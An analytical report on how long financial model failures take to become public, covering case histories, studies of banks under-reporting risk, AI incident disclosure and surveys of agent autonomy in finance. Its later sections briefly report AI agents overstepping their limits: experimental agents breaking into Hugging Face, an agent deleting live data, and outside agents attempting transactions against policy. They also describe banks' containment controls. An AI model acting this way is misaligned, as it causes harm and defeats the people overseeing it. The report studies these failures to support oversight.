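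Most people learned of the error only on 2 August, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Equifax had sent out wrong scores for millions of consumers. Equifax published a statement the same day, but Fortune (2022) noted that the statement didn't give the number of people affected. The company later said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB counted 139,000 people whose scores had fallen by at least 25 points, and more than 600,000 whose scores were at least ten points too low. These counts can all be correct because Equifax's figure includes scores that rose as well as scores that fell.

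Ten weeks is quick for this group, probably because Equifax had to warn the lenders and resellers that had bought the bad scores, and anyone at those firms could have told a reporter. Consumers were less able to detect the error, since a woman whose mortgage cost more because of a stuck date would have found no mistake in her credit report. The CFPB gave a fuller explanation on 17 January 2025, almost three years after the error, in an order whose $15 million penalty also covered Equifax's handling of consumer disputes.

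### Two Sigma's altered models

According to the SEC's order of 16 January 2025, staff at Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion, had recognised by March 2019 that modellers could change settings in live trading models without approval. The firm did not deal with this until August 2023. From November 2021 one researcher used this access to make unauthorised changes to 14 models, which led Two Sigma to make trades it otherwise wouldn't have made.

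A researcher's changes to Two Sigma's investment models made some funds perform over $400 million better and others about $165 million worse. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reported that the firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the allegations. The press had covered the researcher's conduct in 2023, more than a year before the SEC's order. In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged the researcher with fraud, alleging that the changes raised the researcher's pay by making the models look more original than they were.

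The researcher made the changes deliberately, and the firm neglected for a long time to restrict access. The SEC also accused Two Sigma of breaking a whistleblower protection rule, because it had made departing employees declare that they had filed no complaints with the authorities. Since so much of the disclosure in this business comes from leaks and insiders, that clause may have mattered as much as the missing access controls.

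### Zillow and Upstart

Two companies whose models were less regulated publicly disclosed problems much sooner. Zillow, an American property website, also bought houses to resell at a profit. No financial supervisor examined its pricing model. In February 2021 Zillow announced that its algorithm would generate initial offers to homeowners. Investors who later sued allege that by June Zillow was missing its buying targets because the algorithm underestimated how fast prices were rising, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*.

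In October 2021 Zillow stopped making new offers on houses and blamed a shortage of labour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that it soon became clear Zillow had been overpaying. On 2 November the company closed its home-buying business. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million and warned that it would lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter.

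Zillow disclosed the losses quickly but explained them badly. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. The investors instead blame a programme called Project Ketchup, which they say let managers raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). If they are right, Zillow's trouble was partly a human decision to overrule a model that had been too cautious. In its appeal to the Supreme Court, Zillow Group (2026) contended that it revealed these increases only on 9 and 17 November 2021, after closing the business. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027, almost six years after those disclosures.

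Upstart, a Californian lending company, uses a machine-learning model to assess applicants for personal loans. Partner banks make most of the loans. On 9 May 2022 Upstart cut its revenue forecast for the year from about $1.4 billion to $1.25 billion. It also revealed that it held roughly $600 million of loans on its own books, more than twice as much as at the end of 2021. Defaults were rising as pandemic aid ran out, and the investors who usually bought Upstart's loans wanted better returns. Its shares lost more than half their value the next day. In November 2025 the company told investors that its model had responded to signs of economic stress by approving fewer borrowers.

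Under an arrangement dating from 2017, the CFPB promised not to take certain fair-lending action against Upstart in exchange for information about its model. In 2022 Upstart asked to end the arrangement early so that it could change the model without waiting for the CFPB to review the changes. Investors continued to get quarterly results, which are useful for detecting bad loans but not mistaken refusals, because a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. If Upstart's model had made the same mistake as Wells Fargo's, the results might have shown slightly fewer loans.

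### Did regulation cause the delay?

The table gives the five dates for each case except Upstart, which never identified a single fault that could be dated.

| Case | Failure began | Firm found it | Supervisor heard | Public heard | Cause explained in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage ratings | Early 2000s | Unclear | Unclear | 2007, from falling prices and downgrades | 2008 to 2011 |
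| Moody's CPDO bug | September 2006 | January 2007 | Not given | 20 May 2008 | May 2008 in the press, August 2010 by the SEC |
| AXA Rosenberg | April 2007 | June 2009 | 31 March 2010 | 15 April 2010, through clients | February 2011 |
| Wells Fargo | March 2010 | Late 2013, but judged harmless | Not given | 3 August 2018 | August 2018 in outline, December 2022 in more detail |
| Equifax | 17 March 2022 | By early April 2022 | By 31 May 2022 (housing regulator) | 27 May 2022 | May 2022 in outline, January 2025 in more detail |
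| Two Sigma | November 2021 | Weakness by March 2019, changes by August 2023 | Not given | 2023 | January 2025 |
| Zillow | First half of 2021 | By October 2021 | No supervisor | 2 November 2021 | Still disputed |

Whose money an error lost explains how quickly it became public better than whether the firm was regulated. Zillow's error came out within months, while those at most of the regulated firms took years. Zillow owned the houses, so it had to write them down at the end of the quarter and tell its shareholders. Knight Capital also lost its own money, and it identified itself publicly the same day. At Wells Fargo, AXA Rosenberg and Moody's, the losses fell on borrowers, clients and buyers of rated bonds, while the firms' own accounts looked normal.

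Fast disclosure through investors seems to require that the firm bear the loss itself and that the loss appear in its accounts within a quarter or two. Many banks kept mortgage bonds before 2008 and lost heavily on them, but that failure was still slow to emerge because the loans took years to go bad.

A better test of regulation would be a slow, scattered harm at an organisation with no financial supervisor watching its software, such as Britain's Post Office. From 1999 its branches used an accounting system called Horizon, and when software faults produced false shortfalls, the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches. More than 900 of them were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The magazine Computer Weekly first reported the problem in 2009, and a High Court judge explained the faults in December 2019. The problem took about ten years to reach the public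 and twenty to be properly explained, longer than in any of the financial cases.

The rating agencies are also hard to reconcile with the idea that regulation causes delay. Congress gave the SEC authority to register and oversee them only in September 2006, and Moody's was not registered until a year later. By then its committee had already decided to leave the inflated ratings in place, so Moody's hid its bug while it was under almost no supervision.

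Slow, scattered harms stay hidden in most places. These cases contain no good evidence that regulation lengthened the delay in finding them, and one fairly clear example, AXA Rosenberg, where it shortened the delay. The valid criticism of regulation is that close supervision often failed to help. Wells Fargo's mortgage operations were among the most closely watched in the country, yet the error outlasted the OCC's order.

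Regulators did produce better explanations. The SEC's account of AXA Rosenberg's decimal error is detailed enough for another firm to check its own code, and Zillow has published nothing as useful. The mixed view, which predicts late disclosure followed by detailed explanation, fits this group best. The prediction for a leading sector is half right, because employees usually found the faults first, but their firms then did not disclose them or misjudged them.

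Errors that firms fixed quietly can't appear in the table, so the typical delay is probably longer than these dates suggest.

### Agents in the same jobs

An agent that decides who gets easier loan terms would most resemble the Wells Fargo tool. It would turn people down one at a time, with a plausible letter for each. No system would go down, so the 36-hour rule would probably not apply, and the bank's books would still balance. Its mistakes could also be harder to repair than those at Wells Fargo, which could recheck old files with a corrected formula to find who should have qualified. Rerunning an agent might not reproduce its old decisions, so the bank would need a log of each one.

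The same CFPB order contains a close precedent for fraud alerts. From at least 2011 until October 2016, Wells Fargo relied largely on an automated system to flag suspicious deposits for employees to review. If the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts, cutting off access to the money for at least two weeks on average. More than a million customers are sharing over $160 million in compensation. Much of this harm came from the bank's policy of freezing every account, so even a perfectly accurate detector would have reduced the harm without eliminating it. An agent with authority to freeze accounts could apply the same policy without waiting for an employee.

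Unlike with the mortgage error, the customers in that case noticed immediately. Someone who can't pay the rent will phone the bank the same day. But a bank that suspects fraud has good reasons not to explain itself, so neither the customer nor a journalist can easily tell a mistake from a precaution. The firm could know within days about a mistake that the public doesn't hear of for years. The CFPB published its findings six years after the bank had changed the practice.

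Handling complaints is the most worrying of the three jobs, since complaints are how outsiders discover the other two kinds of error. The CFPB found that coding errors at Equifax caused the company to investigate some consumers' disputes late or not at all. When people complained that an item had reappeared in their file after Equifax had deleted it, the company's system had no category for this and recorded the complaint as if the earlier dispute had never happened. An agent that wrongly closes complaints would make its own mistakes and every other system's harder to see, on a larger scale than at Equifax, and the bank's managers would see complaints going down.

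Two of these errors were found when someone compared two models. A Moody's analyst was trying to explain why an investment bank's results differed from Moody's, and an AXA Rosenberg employee was comparing an old risk model with its replacement. If the investment bank had been running Moody's code, the results would have matched and the analyst would have had no reason to investigate. A bank could routinely check its AI agents in the same way by having a second agent decide a sample of the same cases. It would need to choose the second agent carefully, given the evidence that language models tend to share errors even when they come from different suppliers.

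## Statistical studies of what firms disclose about their models

The case histories include only errors that somebody exposed. Economists with access to many banks' risk estimates can find errors that no bank has admitted by comparing the estimates with later losses or with other banks' estimates for the same borrower. Such studies suggest that banks understate risk, and do so more when they have more to gain.

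### Why a bank may prefer an optimistic model

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Capital costs more than deposits, so banks prefer lower capital requirements. Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories and fixed a requirement for each. Under Basel II, which European countries adopted from 2007, large banks could base the requirement for a loan on their own models' estimates of how likely the borrower was to default and how much the bank would lose if that happened.

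Suppose a bank lends €100 million to ordinary companies and uses its own model to estimate their yearly chance of default. Under the Basel II formula, with standard assumptions about losses and maturity, it needs about €9.2 million of capital if the estimate is 2% and about €7.4 million if it is 1%. Halving the estimate therefore frees about €1.8 million of capital.

This can happen without anyone lying, because a risk team often has to choose between two defensible methods and may keep choosing the one that requires less capital.

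### German banks' default estimates

German banks moved to the model-based approach one portfolio at a time, so for some years a bank could have some loans under its own model and others under the traditional rules. Using loan-level data from this period, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that banks systematically under-reported risk, and that banks with more to gain under-reported more.

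In an earlier version, Behn and colleagues estimated that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related paper based on the German credit register, found no such error in the estimates for loans still under the traditional rules. This suggests that the financial crisis does not explain the gap, even though it made almost every credit model look too optimistic, because a recession should have raised defaults in both groups.

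Behn and colleagues also inferred from the loans' interest rates that banks knew loans made under the model-based approach were riskier and charged more for them. If so, the banks reported a lower estimate of risk to their supervisors than the one they used to set interest rates.

Banks could partly choose which portfolios to move first, so the two groups of loans may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Interest rates are also only indirect evidence of what anyone at the bank believed. The study is still the best evidence that a closely supervised model can be wrong for years in its owner's favor. The first version of the paper came out in 2014, about seven years after the rules changed, and did not name any banks.

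### Several banks and one borrower

Big companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that each fund part of the same loan. Each bank separately estimates the chance that the company will default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared these estimates within American syndicates, so that they were comparing banks' estimates for the same loan rather than for different ones.

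Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in the estimated chance of default reached one percentage point, the same as in the €100 million example. The pattern held when Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual level of optimism, so it can't be explained only by some banks always being both optimistic and short of capital.

In the published version, Plosser and Santos found that the effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a lower estimate saves the most or an outsider would find it hardest to object. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they were less informative as well as too low.

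This method can show that two banks disagree but not which is right. It also covers only loans that several banks share, which excludes most mortgages and loans to small firms.

### Trading risk when capital is scarce

Banks report the value-at-risk of their trading, which is the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators multiply this figure by at least three to set the capital requirement. If actual losses exceed the figure too often in a year, the multiplier rises, reaching a maximum of four after ten such days.

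The table shows what a bank with a true value-at-risk of $100 million would gain by reporting a lower figure, assuming 250 trading days a year and normally distributed losses.

| Reported value-at-risk | Expected breaches a year | Capital before the penalty | Capital after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2 or 3 | $300 million | $300 million |
| $80 million | 8 | $240 million | $300 million |
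| $70 million | 13 | $210 million | $280 million |
| $50 million | 31 | $150 million | $200 million |

The multiplier can rise by only a third, so a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter saves capital even after the full penalty. It also saves capital during the months before the breaches accumulate. A supervisor can prevent this by making the bank fix its model, but that takes time too.

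*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The first draft estimated three times as many breaches after a fall of one standard deviation. Bad luck could explain some of this, since a bank that has just lost money may be facing more volatile markets. The published study therefore also used a jump in the Basel penalties, which abruptly changes how much a bank expects to gain by under-reporting, and the results supported the explanation that banks under-report risk to save capital.

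The effect was especially strong when risk across the financial system was high. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a summary of the research, concluded that banks' own figures are least informative when accurate ones matter most. But breaches are rare at a bank with a sound model, so a few bad quarters at a few large banks could greatly affect the size of the estimate.

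The penalty sometimes works, and does so publicly. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reported that American banks' breaches reached their highest level since 2021 in the quarter when President Trump's tariffs upset markets. JP Morgan had to hold billions more in capital. Anyone following bank disclosures could learn of this within months, much sooner than they would learn of a faulty credit model. But tariffs can cause breaches even at an honest bank, so a breach alone does not show that a bank under-reported its risk.

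Stricter rules may not help. The economist Sizova found that after regulators changed the American rules to better capture market risk, banks reported lower risk and under-reported it more often.

### Can supervisors see what one bank hides?

A supervisor with every bank's estimates can compare them for the same borrower, as Plosser and Santos did. If four banks put a company's chance of default at 2% and a fifth puts it at 1%, the fifth stands out. This is a good answer to the claim that a bank can hide an optimistic model, and American supervisors collect the necessary data. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses estimates that banks report confidentially to the Federal Reserve to measure how much lenders disagree.

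Supervisors can find it hard to interpret disagreement between banks' risk estimates for the same company. Jin and colleagues linked it to differences between credit models, banks' incentives and private information. For example, one bank may have lent to the company for twenty years and know something reassuring. A Federal Reserve study of nine banks found substantial differences in their default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. A supervisor therefore could not remove most of the disagreement about defaults by correcting for a steady bias.

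Comparing banks also can't reveal an error that they all share, such as the assumption before 2008 that house prices wouldn't fall nationwide. A supervisor has to wait for outcomes to detect such an error. Suppose every bank estimates a 1% annual chance of default when the truth is 2%. In a portfolio of 1,000 independent loans, the supervisor expects 10 defaults a year and sees about 20. If the estimate were right, that many defaults would happen by chance less than once in 200 years. In a portfolio of 100 loans, the supervisor expects one default and sees about two, which would happen by chance about one year in four. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so the evidence would accumulate more slowly.

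Supervisors eventually limited how far optimistic models could lower a bank's capital requirement, instead of trying to prove which models were wrong. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on a floor for total risk-weighted assets, the figure used to set a bank's capital. Once countries have fully phased it in, a bank can't use its models to reduce that figure below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give.

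### A model that failed because lenders changed

A model can also go wrong even if the bank built it without bias. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) fitted a default model to American subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of their mortgages to investors, and applied it to loans from 2001 to 2006, when they sold many more. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error was larger for borrowers who provided little paperwork about their income.

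A lender that plans to keep a mortgage has reason to check things that aren't in the data, such as whether the borrower's job is about to end. It has much less reason to check if it plans to sell the loan at a price based mainly on the credit score and the size of the deposit. A borrower in 1999 was therefore more likely to repay than one with the same score in 2005, because lenders in 1999 had already turned away more of the bad risks.

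Falling house prices also caused many of these defaults, and the two causes are hard to separate completely. But house prices alone don't easily explain why the model did worst for the borrowers a careful lender would have questioned most.

Most validation would miss this error. A reviewer who tested the model on loans from the late 1990s would have found that it worked, and neither the code nor the data would have changed when lenders became less careful.

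### How long banks take to find their losses

Besides errors in default estimates, banks record operational losses, which come from failed processes and systems, fraud, and misconduct. Most losses caused by AI agents would belong in this category. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied a large international database of these losses in *Operational and Cyber Risks in the Financial Sector* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper. They found that banks took more than a year on average to discover a loss and recognise it in their accounts. Internal fraud and improper business practices took longer to discover than other kinds of loss.

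The time to discovery varies widely around the average, and agents may differ from the people and systems that caused those losses. Still, the average suggests that a failure can go undiscovered inside a firm for a long time, even at large banks with auditors and daily reconciliation. The data leave out losses that banks never discovered, so the true average is probably longer.

McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that American bank holding companies that invested more in AI, measured by how many staff with AI skills they had, had higher operational losses per dollar of assets. Fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures accounted for the difference, which was larger at companies with weaker risk management. Banks that hire AI specialists may differ in other ways, for example by doing more business online, so AI may not have caused all of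 the extra losses. The study also did not measure the use of AI agents. Still, it shows that a pattern can appear in loss data across many banks before any single bank has published an account of an AI failure.

### What companies tell investors

Listed American companies must describe their material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings with the SEC. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete disclosures can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges.

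*Whose Risks Count?* found that companies reported fewer than 2% of known AI incidents in these filings. The paper also examined whether the company had at least warned investors about that type of risk. It began with 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 risk types, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event.

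| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include wrong actions, false output and attacks on the AI system. They did so for only 2% of what the paper calls social system harms, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and concentration of power. An agent that deletes files counts as a system failure under the paper's coding rules, so autonomous failures belong to the group disclosed more often.

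However, that coverage is shallow. In a check of 94 incidents that had been matched to warnings, nearly half of the warnings were general statements about the company's AI, and more than half of the specific ones were Tesla's warnings about car crashes. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match for a chatbot that made things up.

A new warning in a company's filing is weak evidence that the company has had an incident. Of the 972 occasions in the paper's data on which a company first disclosed a risk type, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company, while 27% came in the first quarter of 2024, when companies filed their first full round of annual reports after ChatGPT's release. If a bank adds a paragraph about AI agents to its next filing, the reason is probably that its lawyers have read similar warnings in other companies'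 filings.

The paper gives no separate results for financial firms. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. The researchers labeled incidents by field, including finance, and released the data, so someone could compare finance with other fields. The closest clue is that companies had warned of the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI system, but in only 24% where they used it. Many banks build on other companies' models, so their rate of prior warning may be closer to 24%.

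Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, reached a similar result with a stricter test. They took 307 incidents involving 21 American companies and searched the companies' filings for the next 12 months. The companies specifically disclosed only four incidents (1.3%), and another three appeared only through a related legal matter. For 278 of the rest, the filings contained generic warnings. Both studies use the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent. Ten companies account for 288 of the 307 incidents, and none of them is a bank.

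The few incidents that did reach investors had mostly cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. They include Zillow's write-down of its houses and a $478 million restructuring charge at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. This fits the prediction that disclosures include large, sudden losses but not slow harms. It also shows why filings are a poor source of early signs of trouble with agents. If an agent loses $5 million for a bank that earns $5 billion a year, the loss is 0.1% of the bank's profit, which is too little to matter to a reasonable investor.

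The limited evidence on finance does not suggest that banks are more forthcoming. Oxford Economics' *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* (2026) reviewed recent SEC filings and found no explicit references to AI-related incidents, according to HCLTech, the technology company that co-produced the research. HCLTech sells services to banks and may benefit from their worries about AI, but the result agrees with the academic studies.

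British annual reports are similar. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 reports from 2020 to early 2026. In 2025, 47% of reports from finance mentioned AI as a risk, compared with 41% across all sectors. Many of the finance companies are investment funds with few operations of their own, so the 47% figure is a rough guide to banks. Across all sectors, only 4.3% of reports in 2025 described an AI risk in substantive detail. Four reports in the whole collection described harm that an AI system had caused.

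The disclosure rule for cyberattacks is clearer. The SEC requires listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents on a dedicated part of Form 8-K, its form for urgent news, but it has no equivalent for AI failures. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined what AI incident reporting could learn from the cybersecurity rules. A similar rule for AI would make a bank report a disaster sooner, but it would not cover the $5 million error unless the SEC also dropped the materiality test.

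### What carries over to agents

The incentive to understate risk mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, because an agent that deletes records or sends the wrong letters doesn't reduce the capital a bank needs. The exception is an agent that grades borrowers or helps build the risk models. In the German and American studies, under-reporting was worse where banks had more to gain, so banks may well be more honest with supervisors about agents than about credit risk. They could still have other motives for silence, such as the embarrassment that worried Moody's rating committee or the cost of compensating customers.

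The methods for catching a bad model are harder to apply to AI agents, which may matter more. Economists could test banks' estimates because a default or a trading loss is a clear, recorded outcome, and because several banks had rated the same borrower. Nobody records a comparable outcome for an agent that settles billing disputes, and no two banks' agents handle the same dispute. A supervisor could create the comparison by giving several banks' agents the same test cases. It would learn which agents behave unusually but miss any errors they share.

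Rajan, Seru and Vig's result probably applies to agents most directly. Suppose a bank tests a refund agent for six months while experienced staff check every payment, finds an error rate of 0.1%, and then removes the checks. During the test, staff may have corrected bad customer data before the agent saw it, or sent the strangest requests to a colleague. Customers may also learn which explanations get a refund. The 0.1% measures the agent and the staff together, so the bank would need to measure the error rate again without the staff, perhaps with a low limit on each payment.

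## Surveys and usage data on how far finance lets agents act

Few financial firms seem to have removed the staff who check their agents' work. Most British firms now use agents, but in 2026 only 2% told regulators that they give them a high degree of autonomy. The figure comes from the Bank of England's fourth AI survey with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. It supports the claim that finance deploys agents cautiously, but less strongly than it first appears to.

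### Using AI, using agents and letting them act

A firm that uses AI may only have a formula that scores loan applications, and one that uses agents may still require a person to approve every action. Only agents that act without approval can cause autonomous failures, and few surveys measure how common such agents are.

The British survey's figure for the share of firms using any AI comes from Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), and its figures on agents come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers firms around the world, and the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund helped with the survey. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June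 2026 report by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which allows comparison with the rest of the economy.

| Source | Who answered | Use AI | Use agents | Let agents act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, October 2026 | About 100 British financial firms | 86% | 80% | 2% give high autonomy |
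| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, October 2025 to January 2026 | 352 financial firms worldwide | 81% | 52%, of which 29 points are pilots | – |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026, from CIO Dive | Financial firms | – | 62% | 93% of firms with agents give them autonomy |
| Yotzov and colleagues, February 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives, all industries | 69% | – | – |

AI adoption rates in finance are above the 69% for all industries, although the surveys differ in date and sample. If finance firms are cautious, they seem to be cautious about what they let their agents do rather than about adopting AI.

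The 2% and 93% figures probably measure different things, which would explain the gap between them. An agent that sorts incoming emails on its own but needs permission to send a reply has some autonomy, but not a high level of it. Multiplying the Cloud Security Alliance's two figures gives an estimate that about 58% of financial firms let agents do something on their own. Neither survey's headline figure shows how many firms have an agent that can send a payment, delete a record or change a customer's file without approval. A question about those specific actions would be far more useful to forecasters than one about autonomy in general.

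The 2% figure is also based on very few firms. If two firms out of 100 gave that answer, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 7%, assuming a random sample. The firms reported on themselves, and each counts once, so a bank with thousands of agents has the same weight as an insurer with three. The share of agents with high autonomy could therefore be well above or below 2%.

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also reports a figure of 2%, but as a share of AI uses rather than firms, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Across 118 firms, 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank put semi-autonomous systems, which make a range of decisions alone but leave critical or ambiguous ones to people, at "24% of those". This could mean 24% of the 55%, or about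 13% of all uses. It could also mean 24% of all uses, since the neighbouring figures are shares of the total.

Most of those systems weren't agents. The most common method in 2024 was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction and accounted for 32% of uses. Foundation models, the general-purpose models that today's agents run on, accounted for 17%. A "fully autonomous" use could easily have been a fraud filter that declines card payments, a kind of program banks have run for many years.

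The Cambridge survey has a different bias. About 37% of its financial firms have 50 or fewer employees, participation was voluntary, and the Cambridge researchers warn that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Its 52% is therefore probably too high for the industry in January 2026. The gap between types of firm may be more reliable than the overall percentage. Among financial technology start-ups, 57% were piloting or using agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. Supervision could produce this gap by slowing deployment, but the gap is small, and old computer systems could explain it just as well. Poor data held back 49% of the traditional institutions and 34% of the start-ups.

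Most of the uses are internal. Software engineering was the most mature application of AI: 42% of firms had fully deployed AI for it, and another 33% were developing that use. Many financial firms are therefore likely to first use agents for the kind of work the PocketOS agent was doing, where mistakes don't show up in public prices.

### Trading

Established firms seem to be most careful about trading, the task that produced finance's most visible failures. According to 凤凰网, fewer than a tenth of the British firms expect to let agents execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in November that traders think agents are far from taking over. The traders cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.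 They have an obvious reason to say so because their jobs are at stake, but their employers' rules are consistent with that view.

Parsons (2026), in *Next-gen FX*, reported that banks are using Claude and similar models to help build bots that respond quickly when currency clients ask for a price. Quoting is close to trading, because a client can accept a firm price at once. But a language model that helps write a bot doesn't necessarily run it, and the bot may be a fixed program much like the ones brokers have used for decades.

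Agents may already be trading in more lightly supervised markets, such as cryptocurrency. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, includes a cluster of actions in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. On a ten-point scale, Claude rated these actions 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

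This fits poorly with the mixed view, under which trading would be one of the few tasks where finance gives agents wide freedom. Fixed programs have that freedom, but established firms have so far mostly withheld it from agents. The first trading agent to fail in public may well belong to a crypto trader rather than a bank.

### Banks react to accidents elsewhere

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, Crosman wrote in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (2026) that the intrusion had not directly affected the financial industry but was a warning to banks deploying agents. By 22 September, Crosman was describing banks' need for defences in *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (2026).

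The most specific account of what banks did is Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November. After the OpenAI incidents, several banks set up internal teams to examine their systems. Four people told Reuters that some American banks were limiting what their agents could reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two described tighter credentials and test environments isolated from daily operations. One person said banks were also limiting how long agents could keep working, keeping passwords and records out of their reach, and planning how to carry on if they had to shut an agent down.

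Some of these controls correspond closely to what went wrong at PocketOS. If a bank isolates its test systems and keeps passwords away from agents, each measure separately blocks the route from a test system to live data. A time limit helps less, because the deletion took nine seconds.

This is the most direct evidence so far on which sector's failures become known first. The banks were changing their controls because of failures at technology firms, so finance was learning from others about agents that escape their limits. But the evidence comes from unnamed people describing their employers' motives, and a bank that had caught its own agent misbehaving would have a reason to blame OpenAI for the new rules. The evidence also covers only one kind of failure, involving experimental models under test. That makes AI developers the leading sector here, and an ordinary software firm might have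 been as surprised as a bank.

The reaction also makes finance a worse source of future warnings. One person who spoke to Reuters said the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. When banks use fewer agents and give them narrower permissions, a first failure takes longer to occur. Each public accident in a lightly governed sector may therefore push finance further behind as an indicator of failure.

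Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, suggests that digital identities for agents and better tools for managing them could solve many of the problems behind banks' restrictions. If so, banks might loosen the limits once they can tell which agent did what. An agent with its own identity would also leave a better audit trail than one that uses an employee's login.

### What supervisors are asking

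Supervisors probably know more about deployment than any public survey shows. Anand and colleagues reported in October that three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their advanced models, including whether the banks used technology developed in China, used agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. One senior executive at a large European bank feared potentially major damage to banking and markets within six months.

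The answers could tell a supervisor roughly how many agents a bank runs and what they are allowed to do, which is the exposure figure outsiders lack. The OCC's examination framework will prompt similar questions. But banks give these answers in confidence, so supervisors may soon be able to calculate a failure rate while the public still has to guess at both the number of failures and the exposure.

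Supervisors may be unable to use what firms tell them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that firms are deploying advanced AI faster than supervisors are developing the frameworks and skills to oversee it. Of the firms it surveyed, 40% had reached an advanced stage of using AI, compared with 20% of the regulators. These figures are limited evidence of a gap in oversight, because an examiner can read an agent's log without running an agent. More worryingly, about two-thirds of the firms weren't monitoring their AI for bias or arbitrary discrimination, so they couldn't report such errors even if an examiner asked.

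The Cambridge researchers also doubt that human approval will remain an effective check. In software engineering, they argue, AI produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. A bank can then truthfully report that people approve everything its coding agents do, even though nobody reads most of it. Among firms, 55% named the loss of human oversight as a top risk.

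### Agents that banks didn't choose

A bank can restrict its own agents and still have others acting on its accounts. American banks detected outside agents in customers' accounts that no bank had deployed. Some had attempted transactions in breach of policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, reported the resulting restrictions, which raise questions about who holds a customer's credentials and what permissions go with them. By November, according to Reuters, banks were already blocking outside agents from operating inside accounts and making transactions.

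Suppose a customer's agent pays a $900 electricity bill twice. If it used the customer's own login, even a complete audit trail would probably show two payments by the customer. If the customer complains, the bank may record an ordinary dispute without anyone recognising that an agent made the mistake. Blocking agents produces better information because each blocked attempt is a time-stamped near miss, but only if the bank can tell agents from people. Agents it doesn't recognise can still use the accounts and aren't counted in the statistics.

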